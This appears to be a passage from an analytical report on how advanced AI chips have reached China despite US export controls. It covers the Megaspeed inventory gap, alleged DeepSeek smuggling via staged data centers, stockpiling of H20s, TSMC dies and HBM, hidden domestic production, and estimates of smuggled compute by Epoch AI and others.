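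Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says its services fall within permitted cloud activity. It also says that Alice Huang, its former chief executive, left in August 2025.

Nvidia's explanations of why it dropped Megaspeed are hard to reconcile. According to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026), Jensen Huang told the committee on 3 December that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had put Megaspeed on a no-ship list in June 2025 after Nvidia met resistance when it tried to examine certain units. Yet in November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told no. In about August 2026, Teter reportedly told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity around Alice Huang.

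Nvidia's ban did not stop chips from reaching Megaspeed either. According to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. Nvidia says that since the ban it has sent only parts and replacement components, with the Commerce Department's permission. The November imports were almost certainly not spare parts, because they would fill more than 240 of the 72-chip racks in which Nvidia's partners sell the GB300. A server builder or reseller most likely supplied them from chips Nvidia had already sold.

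The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In June 2025, BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang. The Department of Justice then took over the criminal investigation. The New York Times reported that Commerce halted its investigation after Nvidia's lawyer intervened, according to a summary in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to prosecutors. Both accounts could be true, since prosecutors often ask other agencies to stand back.

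As of 11 November 2026, there were no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported AI hardware, and that Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips. In late November, the US government blacklisted Megaspeed and several related companies over concerns that advanced chips could reach unauthorised users. A blacklisting requires far less proof than a conviction. On the day of the Senate hearing, a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia or Jensen Huang, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

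### What could explain the gap

The 50,000 chips are missing from a catalogue. Several things could explain that without any smuggling, and investigators could check each of them.

| Innocent explanation | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The chips were in boxes, waiting for installation | Opening the boxes, switching the machines on and matching serial numbers |
| They arrived after Nvidia's checks | The date of each site visit, set against the date of each import |
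| They were running at sites Nvidia did not visit | Leases and electricity bills for those sites |
| The customs figures are too high | Invoices and serial numbers from every supplier |
| Megaspeed lawfully moved or sold them to another country | Export papers, and confirmation from whoever now has the machines |

The first explanation has the most support. Jensen Huang said that some of Megaspeed's equipment stayed boxed before deployment, and Nvidia says it found the missing hardware in warehouses. But Nvidia did not say how much it found, and the dummies in the Super Micro case show that a full warehouse is weak evidence unless someone has opened the boxes. Megaspeed's resistance to inspection is also a mildly bad sign. A cloud company might reasonably refuse to let a supplier handle machines that its customers were using, but that reason would not apply to machines still in their boxes.

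Timing could explain a good part of the gap. Bloomberg's total runs to the end of November 2025, but Nvidia was describing the results of its checks by mid-November. If the total includes the 17,544 GB300s imported that month, and most of them arrived too late for the checks, they alone would explain about a third of the missing chips.

Some of the chips could also be at unvisited sites. Nvidia is still investigating Megaspeed affiliates that it learned about from recent news reports, so its earlier list of sites may have been incomplete. But 50,000 working chips would be hard to overlook for long, because they would need more than 60 megawatts at the power draw of an H100 server, and Blackwell chips use more. A landlord and an electricity supplier would be sending very large bills. US officials had noticed that Megaspeed imported more chips than its disclosed data centers seemed able to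 hold.

The customs figures could be too high or too low. For example, a server that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia would appear in both countries' import records. Bloomberg may well have corrected for this, and Nvidia's own figures undercount its partners' sales, so there is little reason to prefer them.

The most damaging evidence so far is a Bloomberg report of 27 November 2026 that a Shanghai data center with links to Alice Huang had installed a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) identifies the rack as a GB300 system. Bloomberg's reporters found the serial numbers in Chinese documents. The Taiwanese server builder Gigabyte matched them to a machine it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai*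 (2026). Gigabyte said it did not know how the rack had reached China, and it would not name the customer or say whether Megaspeed was a customer.

One rack is a tiny part of 50,000 chips, but there may be more. According to Chinese central bank records that Reuters examined, companies with links to Alice Huang had used up to $270 million of AI equipment as collateral for loans and had registered much of it at the same site. At the price Megaspeed paid for its GB300s, that sum would buy about 6,000 chips, though some of the equipment may be older or Chinese-made. The rack also weakens Jensen Huang's old argument that the newest systems are too heavy to smuggle, since someone got a complete one from Malaysia to Shanghai within about a year.

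Some chips from Megaspeed's network probably reached China, but the evidence doesn't support counting all 50,000 as smuggled. In its model, Epoch AI similarly allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, though it assumes that at least half of the servers in the Super Micro case did.

The 86,000 catalogued chips may not have stayed where Nvidia found them either. Its checks established only where the chips were on the day of the inspection, and a smuggler who expected one could wait until it was over before moving them.

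### DeepSeek and the emptied data centers

DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, allegedly got chips that way. In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that it was using several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips to develop its next model. According to the site's unnamed sources, intermediaries first installed the chips in data centers in countries where Nvidia could lawfully sell them. After suppliers' inspectors had visited and seen a working site, the intermediaries reportedly took the servers apart and sent them to China in pieces.

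Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence for the story of "phantom" data centers and considered such smuggling far-fetched, but would follow up any tip. In February 2026 a senior US official, also unnamed, told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, probably at a site in Inner Mongolia. The official did not say how the government got this information.

The evidence here is weaker than for the Shanghai rack. Nobody has published serial numbers or shipping papers, and prosecutors have not set out the allegation in court. The official's statement makes it more credible that DeepSeek had the chips, but does little to support the account of how they got there.

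The alleged method makes commercial sense, however. Epoch AI estimates that restricted servers can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. On a $100 million consignment, the mark-up would be $50 million to $100 million, enough to pay for a temporary lease, an installation crew and a few weeks of electricity. Smugglers have evidently dealt with inspections before. In one of Epoch AI's cases, a broker calling himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. Because the order was so large, Nvidia required an on-site visit to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

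A staged data center is also harder to expose than a warehouse of dummies. The machines are genuine and working, and their serial numbers match the invoice. The catalogue would show no shortfall like Megaspeed's to attract attention. An inspector would have to come back unannounced, or get some continuing signal from the machines, to learn that they were gone.

Even 4,000 Blackwell chips are enough to make some difference to frontier training, since they have about the computing power of 10,000 H100s.

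### Renting chips that stay abroad

Instead of smuggling chips, a Chinese developer can rent them in a country such as Malaysia and copy the finished model back to China. Chinese companies do this on a large scale. Megaspeed leases Nvidia capacity to Alibaba at many of its Southeast Asian sites, according to Crypto News Navigator. The New York Times described vast data centers that Chinese companies had built in the region in a legal grey area, and credited them with helping China's progress in AI. The Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opened the December hearing by citing reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Epoch AI leaves rented chips out of its estimate of smuggling. Because of these rentals, Chinese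 developers have had more computing power than the number of chips in China would suggest.

Renting chips gives a state computing power quickly and without the smuggler's mark-up, on machines that someone else installs and repairs. The most valuable product, a trained model, is a set of files that is easy to take home. The state keeps the model even if the cloud company cuts off access after the training run. It would still need chips to run the model, but smaller or older machines could share that work.

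Rental does not give the state a stockpile, because the chips belong to someone else and are in a country whose government can inspect them, tax them or switch them off. Megaspeed's largest landlord has already dropped it as a tenant, which shows that a third party's business decision can put capacity at risk. A government planning to break an agreement on AI would have to expect other countries to cut off its rented chips as soon as they discovered the breach, leaving it with only the chips it had at home.

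Keeping the work secret from the operator would also be difficult. Even if an intermediary hid the customer's name and split the contract among several accounts, the operator would have to link the machines for a large training run, so it would know they were all working on one job, though it might not know what the job was.

Rented chips could still help a state hide a project by freeing chips at home. If Alibaba does its commercial work in Malaysia, more of the chips in China are available for projects that the government wants to keep secret. Inspectors who counted only the chips inside China would underestimate how many the state could spare, even if their count was accurate.

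### What the November 2026 rule reveals

The licence rule of 19 November 2026 covers chips for data centers abroad that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It also covers most chip shipments to five countries, including Malaysia and Indonesia. The rule makes a chip's legal status depend on who will use it, as well as on who buys it and where it goes.

The requirement for those five countries is probably the more useful part for counting chips, because each application should give BIS a buyer, a destination and a quantity before the machines leave. If the rule had existed in 2023 and suppliers had obeyed it, BIS would have had applications covering most of Megaspeed's imports into Malaysia and Indonesia, whichever server builder had sold the machines. Officials could have added up the quantities instead of relying on a count from Nvidia that turned out to be 50,000 too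 low.

The new files will contain little about chips that arrived before the rule, including everything Megaspeed imported up to November 2025. They won't cover Chinese-made chips that involve no American export. A licence also records what the exporter expected at the time of sale, and the machines can be moved the next month. Gigabyte already required customers to promise in writing not to divert its servers, and told them not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed companies, but one of its racks still ended up in Shanghai.

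Information about users is harder to get than information about deliveries. When Senator Andy Kim pressed Jensen Huang about companies that rent out Nvidia's chips, Huang replied that their users were not his customers and that knowing the end user was a real problem. The cloud company knows whom it bills, but that may be a reseller or a newly formed affiliate in Singapore. By spreading their work across several operators, some renters may also stay below whatever amount of computing power BIS treats as significant.

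A perfect list of users would not change the count of chips. If a Malaysian operator replaced Alibaba with a Japanese customer, the number of chips in Malaysia and in China would stay the same. The list would matter more under an agreement that limited how countries used chips, because a host country could declare every chip correctly while another country used those chips for a forbidden training run.

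The rule may also make that list less accurate. When rental was mostly legal, a data center in Malaysia had little reason to disguise a Chinese customer, so its billing records probably showed fairly well who was using the machines. Now the operator could lose its next delivery of chips if a large contract names a Chinese customer.

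## Buying ahead of a ban and stockpiling parts

A company that expects a ban can buy chips legally before it begins, without needing shell companies or staged data centers. Buying early is also cheaper than waiting, because smuggled servers sell at a mark-up. Even if servers bought at list price age in a warehouse for a while, the buyer can still be better off than if it had bought smuggled ones later. The seller also wants to ship as much as possible before it loses the market.

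The resulting stock is hard to reverse because export controls govern shipments, and BIS cannot recall a chip from a Chinese data center. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, states that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, a few months before the first controls. DeepSeek says it later trained its V3 model on H800s. It released the model in December 2024, more than a year after the United States had banned exports of that chip. A later rule can do little more than make such a stock harder to maintain by cutting off spare parts and support.

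### An order for 1.3 million H20s

By early 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s from Nvidia, worth over $16 billion, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. That is about $12,300 a chip. China already had roughly a million H20s, so the orders would have more than doubled its stock.

Fear of a ban was probably only part of the motive. New rules on the H20 were reportedly ready, but demand for chips to run finished models was also growing fast. The H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, yet IFP rates it 20% faster than an H100 at running models.

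Much of the order never arrived. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that China bought just under 1.5 million H20s up to April 2025, when the licence requirement halted sales. If Nvidia shipped about a million in 2024, as CSIS reports, roughly 500,000 followed in early 2025. Even if all of those belonged to the big order, some 800,000 chips were still undelivered when sales stopped. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by a chip-research firm, is consistent with this, stating in September 2025 that Nvidia had at least several hundred thousand H20s left to sell. Counting the whole order as delivered would overstate China's stock by about 120,000 H100e.

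The order may also have been illegal. An existing rule prohibited exports of H20s for use in a supercomputer above a certain size. IFP calculated that to stay under the limit, the three companies would have had to spread the chips over about 500 data centers with fewer than 2,700 each, which nobody building AI systems would want to do. Shortly afterwards, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had taken the same view. Nvidia could not have known on the day of a sale whether it was legal, because that depended on what the buyers built later.

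### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip has one die, the small rectangle of silicon that does a chip's arithmetic, and the more powerful 910C has two of the same kind. Huawei could not order these dies from TSMC ahead of a ban, because US rules had cut it off in 2020. Instead, TSMC made them for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and they ended up with Huawei. Epoch AI calls Sophgo a shell company in this transaction and estimates the purchase at roughly $500 million of wafers. Sophgo has denied any business relationship with Huawei.

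Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million dies. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, also estimated nearly three million. Government officials told CSIS it was more than two million, which is consistent with both estimates.

Dies are much easier to store than servers. At about 80 to a wafer, 2.9 million dies would fit on about 36,000 wafers if every die worked, and factories carry wafers in boxes of 25. The same dies, made into finished 910Cs, could fill about 180,000 eight-chip servers.

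The scheme came to light in autumn 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, opened a 910B and found a TSMC die inside, according to Reuters' *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe* (2025). TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. That October it also told the US and Taiwanese governments that a chip it had made for a customer might have reached a restricted company, the Taipei Times (2025) reported, citing TSMC's annual report. In November the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending advanced AI chips to China, and in January 2025 it blacklisted Sophgo, but Huawei kept the dies it had already received.

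Heim told Reuters that the dies were plainly designed for AI, so TSMC should not have made them for a company headquartered in China. In April 2025 two people familiar with the investigation said that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion penalty would be consistent with the $500 million estimate. At that point the Commerce Department had taken no public action against TSMC. The company said it was cooperating and had not supplied Huawei since September 2020, which can be true of direct sales even if millions of dies reached Huawei through Sophgo.

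The Sophgo affair also led to the January 2025 rule that makes foundries presume an advanced chip is restricted. But the Trump administration soon said it would not enforce another regulation that the foundry rule refers to, and the journalist Alper reported that this had left enforcement of the foundry rule in doubt. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that a loophole was still open, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). In August John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, published a letter asking BIS to make clear that the rule still applied. BIS tightened the rule that November, which presumably answers his request.

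Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has also used shell companies to get TSMC to make its network switches and data-center processors, and that Huawei is stockpiling the switches. They cite no teardown for this, so it is less certain than the account of the dies.

### Seven million memory stacks in a month

A die without high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is idle most of the time because data reaches it too slowly. In 2024 Chinese companies could make hardly any HBM, so the usefulness of Huawei's die stockpile was limited by how much HBM the company could get.

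The US government gave China time to stockpile high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before restricting its sale. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that Washington planned to restrict HBM sales to China. BIS announced the controls on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung alone supplied China with 11.4 million stacks, including seven million in the few weeks between the announcement and the deadline. Other suppliers brought the total to about 13 million. China was an important market for Samsung's memory because the company had failed to win much business from Western AI-chip designers.

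When TechInsights took apart a Huawei 910C in 2025, it found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a letter from the Select Committee on China (2025). Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei had stockpiled enough memory for at least a year of planned production, mostly from Samsung and possibly through shell companies. If Huawei did use shell companies, Samsung may not have known who the buyer was, but the sales needed no licence before the deadline.

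The comparison with the H20 shows how much a grace period matters. Buyers of both products had heard that controls might be coming. H20 sales stopped when the government told Nvidia directly, leaving most of the order undelivered. Everyone knew the closing date for memory sales, and more than half of the stockpile went through in the final month.

Some HBM kept reaching China after the deadline. Two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, allegedly sent non-functional chips there with HBM attached, presumably so that someone could remove the memory. Epoch AI estimates this trade from unusual jumps in the distributors' monthly revenue, but calls the result highly speculative.

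### From parts to finished chips

The number of 910Cs Huawei could have made from these parts depends on how many dies and memory stacks it had and how many chips survived packaging. Each 910C needs two dies and 128 gigabytes of memory, or eight 16-gigabyte stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. Industry sources told CSIS in early 2025 that about 75% of chips survived packaging.

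| Step | Limit set by dies | Limit set by memory |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in stock | 2.9 million | 10.4 million |
| Parts per 910C | 2 | 8 |
| Chips Huawei could start | 1.45 million | 1.3 million |
| Chips finished at 75% yield | About 1,090,000 | 975,000 |

Huawei would have run out of memory first, finishing 975,000 chips with 300,000 dies left over. ChinaTalk's figures put each chip at about 0.77 H100e, so the 975,000 chips would equal roughly 750,000 H100e. That probably overstates their performance, since DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C gave about 60% of an H100's performance when running models. If Huawei had received all 13 million memory stacks, it would have run out of dies first and finished about 1.09 million chips.

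Some published figures leave out the packaging loss. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an earlier analysis from Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, says that 2.9 million dies are enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Those chips would use all 2.9 million dies, so the calculation assumes that every package works.

In practice Huawei made both models with its parts. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 it had used the stockpile to make about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs. Together these chips contain 6.1 million stacks. At Epoch AI's assumed packaging yield of 80%, Huawei would have used 7.6 million stacks to make them, leaving 2.8 million, enough for another 280,000 finished 910Cs in 2026.

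This remainder is much less certain than the totals behind it. If Huawei received all 13 million stacks, a quarter more than the starting figure used here, 5.4 million would be left and the estimated stock would nearly double, from 280,000 chips to 540,000. Any estimate of a hidden stockpile by subtraction has the same problem, because the errors in two large totals carry over into the small difference between them.

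### Chips made at home

Chinese companies have also stockpiled chipmaking machines, which can keep producing for years. According to Patel and colleagues, Japan and the Netherlands often match American equipment controls six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese buyers time to rush in orders. Industry sources told CSIS that two Chinese firms, SiEn and Pensun, had bought American tools on the assurance that they would make only less advanced chips. One source described the approach as "buy everything you can, while you can". Much of the equipment sat idle until late 2024, when the firms agreed to sell it to SMIC, China's leading foundry. SMIC used it to expand the plant that makes Huawei's dies. American rules allowed the original sales, and BIS had no practical way to stop the firms from transferring the machines to another factory in China.

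Estimates of how many AI chips China makes vary widely. For 2025, Patel and colleagues put Huawei's output at 805,000 Ascends, close to Epoch AI's 800,000, and reject another reported figure of 200,000 as far too low. For 2026, Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million Ascends, or 880,000 H100e, which is less than 4% of the computing capacity it expects Nvidia to produce. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei also expected to make 1.5 million.

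Patel and colleagues had expected output to fall in 2026 as the foreign memory ran out. They thought domestic HBM would suffice for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI similarly expects domestic HBM to supply about 240,000 chips. The difference between the two forecasts comes mostly from a new model, the 950PR, which accounts for 750,000 of the 1.5 million chips and uses slower memory that Chinese factories can already make in quantity. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so it suits fewer tasks, but Huawei can build it without HBM, which makes the HBM shortage less of a limit on its output.

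Even the 240,000 figure is uncertain. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the supplier. Outsiders trying to check Huawei's output against its memory purchases would therefore not know whose sales to look up.

ChinaTalk estimates that all Chinese chipmakers had supplied about 904,000 H100e by early 2026, with a 90% interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of this, and Alibaba, Cambricon, Baidu and Hygon for most of the rest. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese-made chips already provided about half of the AI computing capacity physically in China.

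A state could hide such chips more easily than imported ones. Companies under several governments hold records of an Nvidia chip, while every company in the supply chain of an Ascend made entirely from domestic parts is under Beijing's authority. Huawei is also building its own factories and owns a toolmaker, SiCarrier, so in time a single company could hold most of the records. A factory's operator could report fewer chips than it made, or remove some before their serial numbers appeared on any outside list.

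Nobody has to declare Ascend production to foreign inspectors today, so there are no false declarations to study. But a dispute over SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work, suggests how a factory might make one. Sources told CSIS that about 16 of the 80 dies on each wafer worked fully, a yield of 20%. The Financial Times reported 40%. CSIS's sources rejected that figure, and CSIS suggests the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that worked only partly.

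Suppose a factory declares a 20% yield but achieves 40%. For every 1,000 wafers a month, it reports 16,000 good dies and hides another 16,000. The hidden dies are enough to start 8,000 910Cs a month and finish 6,000, or 72,000 a year, equivalent to about 55,000 H100e. SMIC was making around 20,000 wafers a month on this process in early 2025, so 1,000 would be about 5% of its production. The factory's records of wafers, chemicals and electricity would be accurate. Only the count of rejected dies would be false, and an inspector would have to test the scrap to detect this.

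The missing chips would still need about 770,000 stacks of memory a year, and someone would have to leave those out of the memory maker's books too. A design like the 950PR uses ordinary memory, which would be harder to trace because phones and laptops use similar parts.

The number of chips that factories could hide will grow as China makes more of its own. Analysts expect domestic chips to supply 90% of China's market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make around one million H100e a year by 2028 with Chinese HBM alone, and 12 to 18 million in 2030 on optimistic assumptions about memory. If factories left 5% of that output off the books, they would hide around 50,000 H100e in 2028 and 600,000 to 900,000 in 2030.

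The same concern applies to other countries with advanced chip factories. One percent of the computing capacity Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026 is 230,000 H100 equivalents, about a quarter of Huawei's output. TSMC makes most of these Nvidia chips in Taiwan, where the American government does not have sole control, but it is building more factories in the United States.

### Notice of an agreement

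Negotiations to limit AI would probably give far more warning than the memory controls did. Governments might negotiate for a year or more, and those taking part would know the likely terms before anyone else. A state that intended to cheat could use that time to buy chips, move them and decide which records to keep.

Buying early would help the state less than it helped Huawei. A chip that arrives before an export ban takes effect is useful even if everyone knows about it, but a chip helps a state cheat on an agreement only if the state can leave it off its declaration. The state could not hide a rush of deliveries like Samsung's, because analysts had estimated its size within a year and Samsung's own sales records would show it more exactly. The state would gain more from the notice by moving chips it already had, or by starting to under-report output at its own factories before inspectors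 arrived.

A surge in orders would also be weak evidence of bad faith. If the agreement set each country's limit in proportion to its existing stock, honest governments would hurry to buy as well. Negotiators could discourage this by basing the limits on stocks at a date before the talks began and asking foreign suppliers for their records from that time. For chips made in a state's own factories, they would have only the records the state chose to keep.

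## Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China

Nobody has counted how many AI chips have been smuggled into China, so every published total is an extrapolation from the some consignments that prosecutors have described and journalists' interviews with some dealers. The most detailed estimate, which Epoch AI made in April 2026, has a central value of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central value is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity at the time, roughly what the American developer xAI had, and a third of the capacity in China. Smuggled chips would be about a fifth of China's capacity at the bottom of the interval and well over half at the top.

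Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. Its diversion estimate starts with known losses from the supply chain outside China, and its resale estimate starts with dealers inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip is both diverted and resold, so the two estimates should be similar.

Both routes use Monte Carlo simulation, which starts by giving each uncertain input a range of values. The simulation draws a random value from every range, computes the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval is the range that holds the central 90% of results.

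### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI's list has twelve alleged cases, from a student with six A100s to the Super Micro servers. Together they cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Super Micro (141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed (111,000 H100e) make up nearly nine-tenths of the H100e total. Two other entries, worth $140 million and $250 million, appear to be the Singapore fraud case, since they add up to its $390 million. The list leaves out attempts that clearly failed, such as the blocked Thai order.

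To allow for chips that never reached China, Epoch AI counts between half and all of the Super Micro servers and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then reduces all its counts by about a fifth (90% interval 6% to 39%) to allow for false or exaggerated reports. Finally, it accounts for unreported cases by dividing by a detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light. Its median estimate is about 25%, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, though a footnote gives the upper bound as 60%.

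A simplified version of the calculation uses the midpoint of each range. Three-quarters of the Super Micro capacity is 106,000 H100e, and half of Megaspeed's is about 55,000. The other ten cases add roughly 30,000, for a total of 191,000. Subtracting a fifth leaves 153,000. If that is a quarter of the real trade, the total is 612,000. The full simulation has a lower median, about 530,000, but midpoints are only a crude approximation of skewed ranges.

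| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) | Part that nobody has reported |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 1,377,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 | 459,000 |
| 50% | 306,000 | 153,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 | 38,000 |

These rows differ only in the guessed detection rate, but the total varies eightfold, from 191,000 to 1.53 million. That range nearly matches the 90% interval for the full diversion route, 180,000 to 1.6 million. Better evidence about individual cases would therefore narrow the estimate very little while the detection rate is unknown.

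Epoch AI based its median partly on estimated detection rates for other crimes, about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It thinks fraud is a better comparison than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. That seems right, since a server builder's order book goes back years, while police who seize one shipment of cocaine may learn little about earlier ones. Still, those rates describe other crimes with other investigators, and the people who estimated them also had to guess how much went undetected.

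A single detection rate also probably does not fit every case. Company-1's orders were big enough to alarm Super Micro's compliance staff, while a dealer who moves a few dozen chips may never attract attention. If half of the large-scale trade has been detected but only a tenth of the small-scale trade, then on the simplified figures the two big cases would represent about 258,000 H100e and the ten smaller ones 240,000, or roughly 500,000 in all. The total hardly changes, but most of the undetected trade would be in small consignments, which are much harder to find.

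At a 25% detection rate, the 459,000 unreported H100e would take about five more operations on Company-1's scale, or nearly a hundred like that of "Mike", a broker on Epoch AI's list with 4,800 chips. A hundred operations of Mike's size is believable, given how many dealers reporters have found in China, but five more on Company-1's scale would probably have been noticed.

Some cases have surfaced since April, including Greg Lui's alleged shipments, which would come to around 12,000 H100s at $25,000 a chip. The estimate already allowed for unseen cases, and this was presumably one of them, so multiplying the 12,000 by four and adding the result to the total would overcount. A new case should mostly move chips from the unreported part of the total to the reported part. If few such cases appear over the coming years, that will be evidence for a higher detection rate and a smaller total.

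### Counting dealers

The resale-based estimate draws heavily on *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Wall Street Journal reporters had found more than 70 Chinese distributors advertising restricted chips in 2024 and made contact with 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist allowed for half to double the number found advertising, 38 to 150, and assumed each distributor sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month.

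Epoch AI used the same ranges for 2024. For 2025 it widened the number of dealers to between 20 and 200, because fewer reporters had counted them. It also raised the top of the sales range for the months when the United States blocked the H20, after the Financial Times described one dealer, Gate of the Era, selling almost $400 million of chips in that period. Finally, it added chips that end users arranged to import without a dealer, guessing that dealers handle about 82% of the trade (90% interval 57% to 96%). The resulting median is 700,000 H100e through 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

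The 2024 part can also be done by hand. For ranges this wide, the sensible midpoint is the geometric mean (the square root of the bottom times the top). That gives 75 dealers selling 130 chips a month each, or 117,000 chips a year. Dividing by 82% gives about 143,000.

Sales per dealer are the weakest part of the estimate. Grunewald and Fist averaged the press reports and got only about 200 chips per dealer per year, or 15,000 across 75 dealers. They used this average as the bottom of their range because reporters had also described single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. Those three orders would make up about 60% of a 15,000-chip market, so the average is almost certainly too low, though that doesn't mean the right figure is near 1,600 chips per dealer per year, the midpoint of their range.

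Dealers also vary widely in how much they sell. The Financial Times put sales of smuggled chips during the H20 ban at more than $1 billion, and Gate of the Era alone would account for about 40% of that. With a seller this large, multiplying the number of dealers by a typical volume gives a poor estimate unless the data include the biggest sellers. Dealers may also sell to one another, in which case the estimate would count the same chip twice.

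Epoch AI converts that $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e, over roughly a quarter of a year. At that pace, about 176,000 H100e would be smuggled in a full year. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 480,000. The two figures don't conflict, because the newspaper's was a minimum, but most of the smuggling in Epoch AI's estimate is beyond what reporters documented.

### Blending the two routes

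Epoch AI combines the routes by taking a weighted average of one random draw from each, with more weight on diversion because it rests on cases with specific quantities. But the combined median, 660,000, is closer to the resale figure because both distributions have long upper tails, and occasional very large draws pull the averages up. Averaging also narrows the interval, since a high draw from one route is often averaged with a low draw from the other.

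This assumes that errors in the two routes partly cancel, which is optimistic because both rely on some of the same journalism. A more cautious method would pick one of the two routes at random in each run. The median would then be near 600,000, and the interval would run from about 200,000 to nearly 2 million.

Epoch AI also calls it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e. But if its diversion-based estimate has the usual skewed distribution, that estimate leaves roughly a one-in-five chance that the total is lower.

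### Why counts of chips and H100e disagree

Grunewald and Fist's median estimate is that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Most of this comes from their calculation for dealers, which represents shell companies placing many small orders. They also simulated a bulk route, in which one to ten cloud companies in Asia each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert between 40% and 99% of them. If three such companies each bought 32,000 chips and diverted 70%, this route would supply about 67,000 chips a year.

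They estimated only a 20% chance that smugglers used the bulk route in 2024. That looks low in hindsight, since nearly nine-tenths of the capacity in Epoch AI's cases involves two companies that bought on a very large scale, though much of that capacity dates from 2025.

ChinaTalk used the 140,000 chips as its figure for 2024 and simulated 2025 separately, getting a median of 312,000 H100e. The total for both years is 452,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 193,500 to 1,345,000. ChinaTalk got that range by adding the low ends for the two years and then the high ends, which is right only if the estimates for both years are too high or too low together. The simulation is also very sensitive to news. The Super Micro indictment alone raised the 2025 median by 30%, from 240,000 H100e.

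By the number of chips, the estimates are fairly close. They differ more in H100e, because the analysts make different assumptions about which models the smugglers carried. Epoch AI set out the medians in both units:

| Year and source | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 | 103,000 | 0.76 |
| 2024, Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 0.94 |
| 2025, ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 1.44 |
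| 2025, Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 | 1.71 |

For 2024, Grunewald and Fist assume that about a third of the smuggled chips were the slower A100s, while Epoch AI assumes about a sixth. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half were from the much faster Blackwell generation, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes. This is reasonable because the Financial Times described the B200 as the most sought-after and widely available model in China, and most of Megaspeed's missing chips seem to be Blackwells.

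ChinaTalk also counted each of the 140,000 chips as one H100e. Converting the A100s properly would lower its total from 452,000 to about 415,000.

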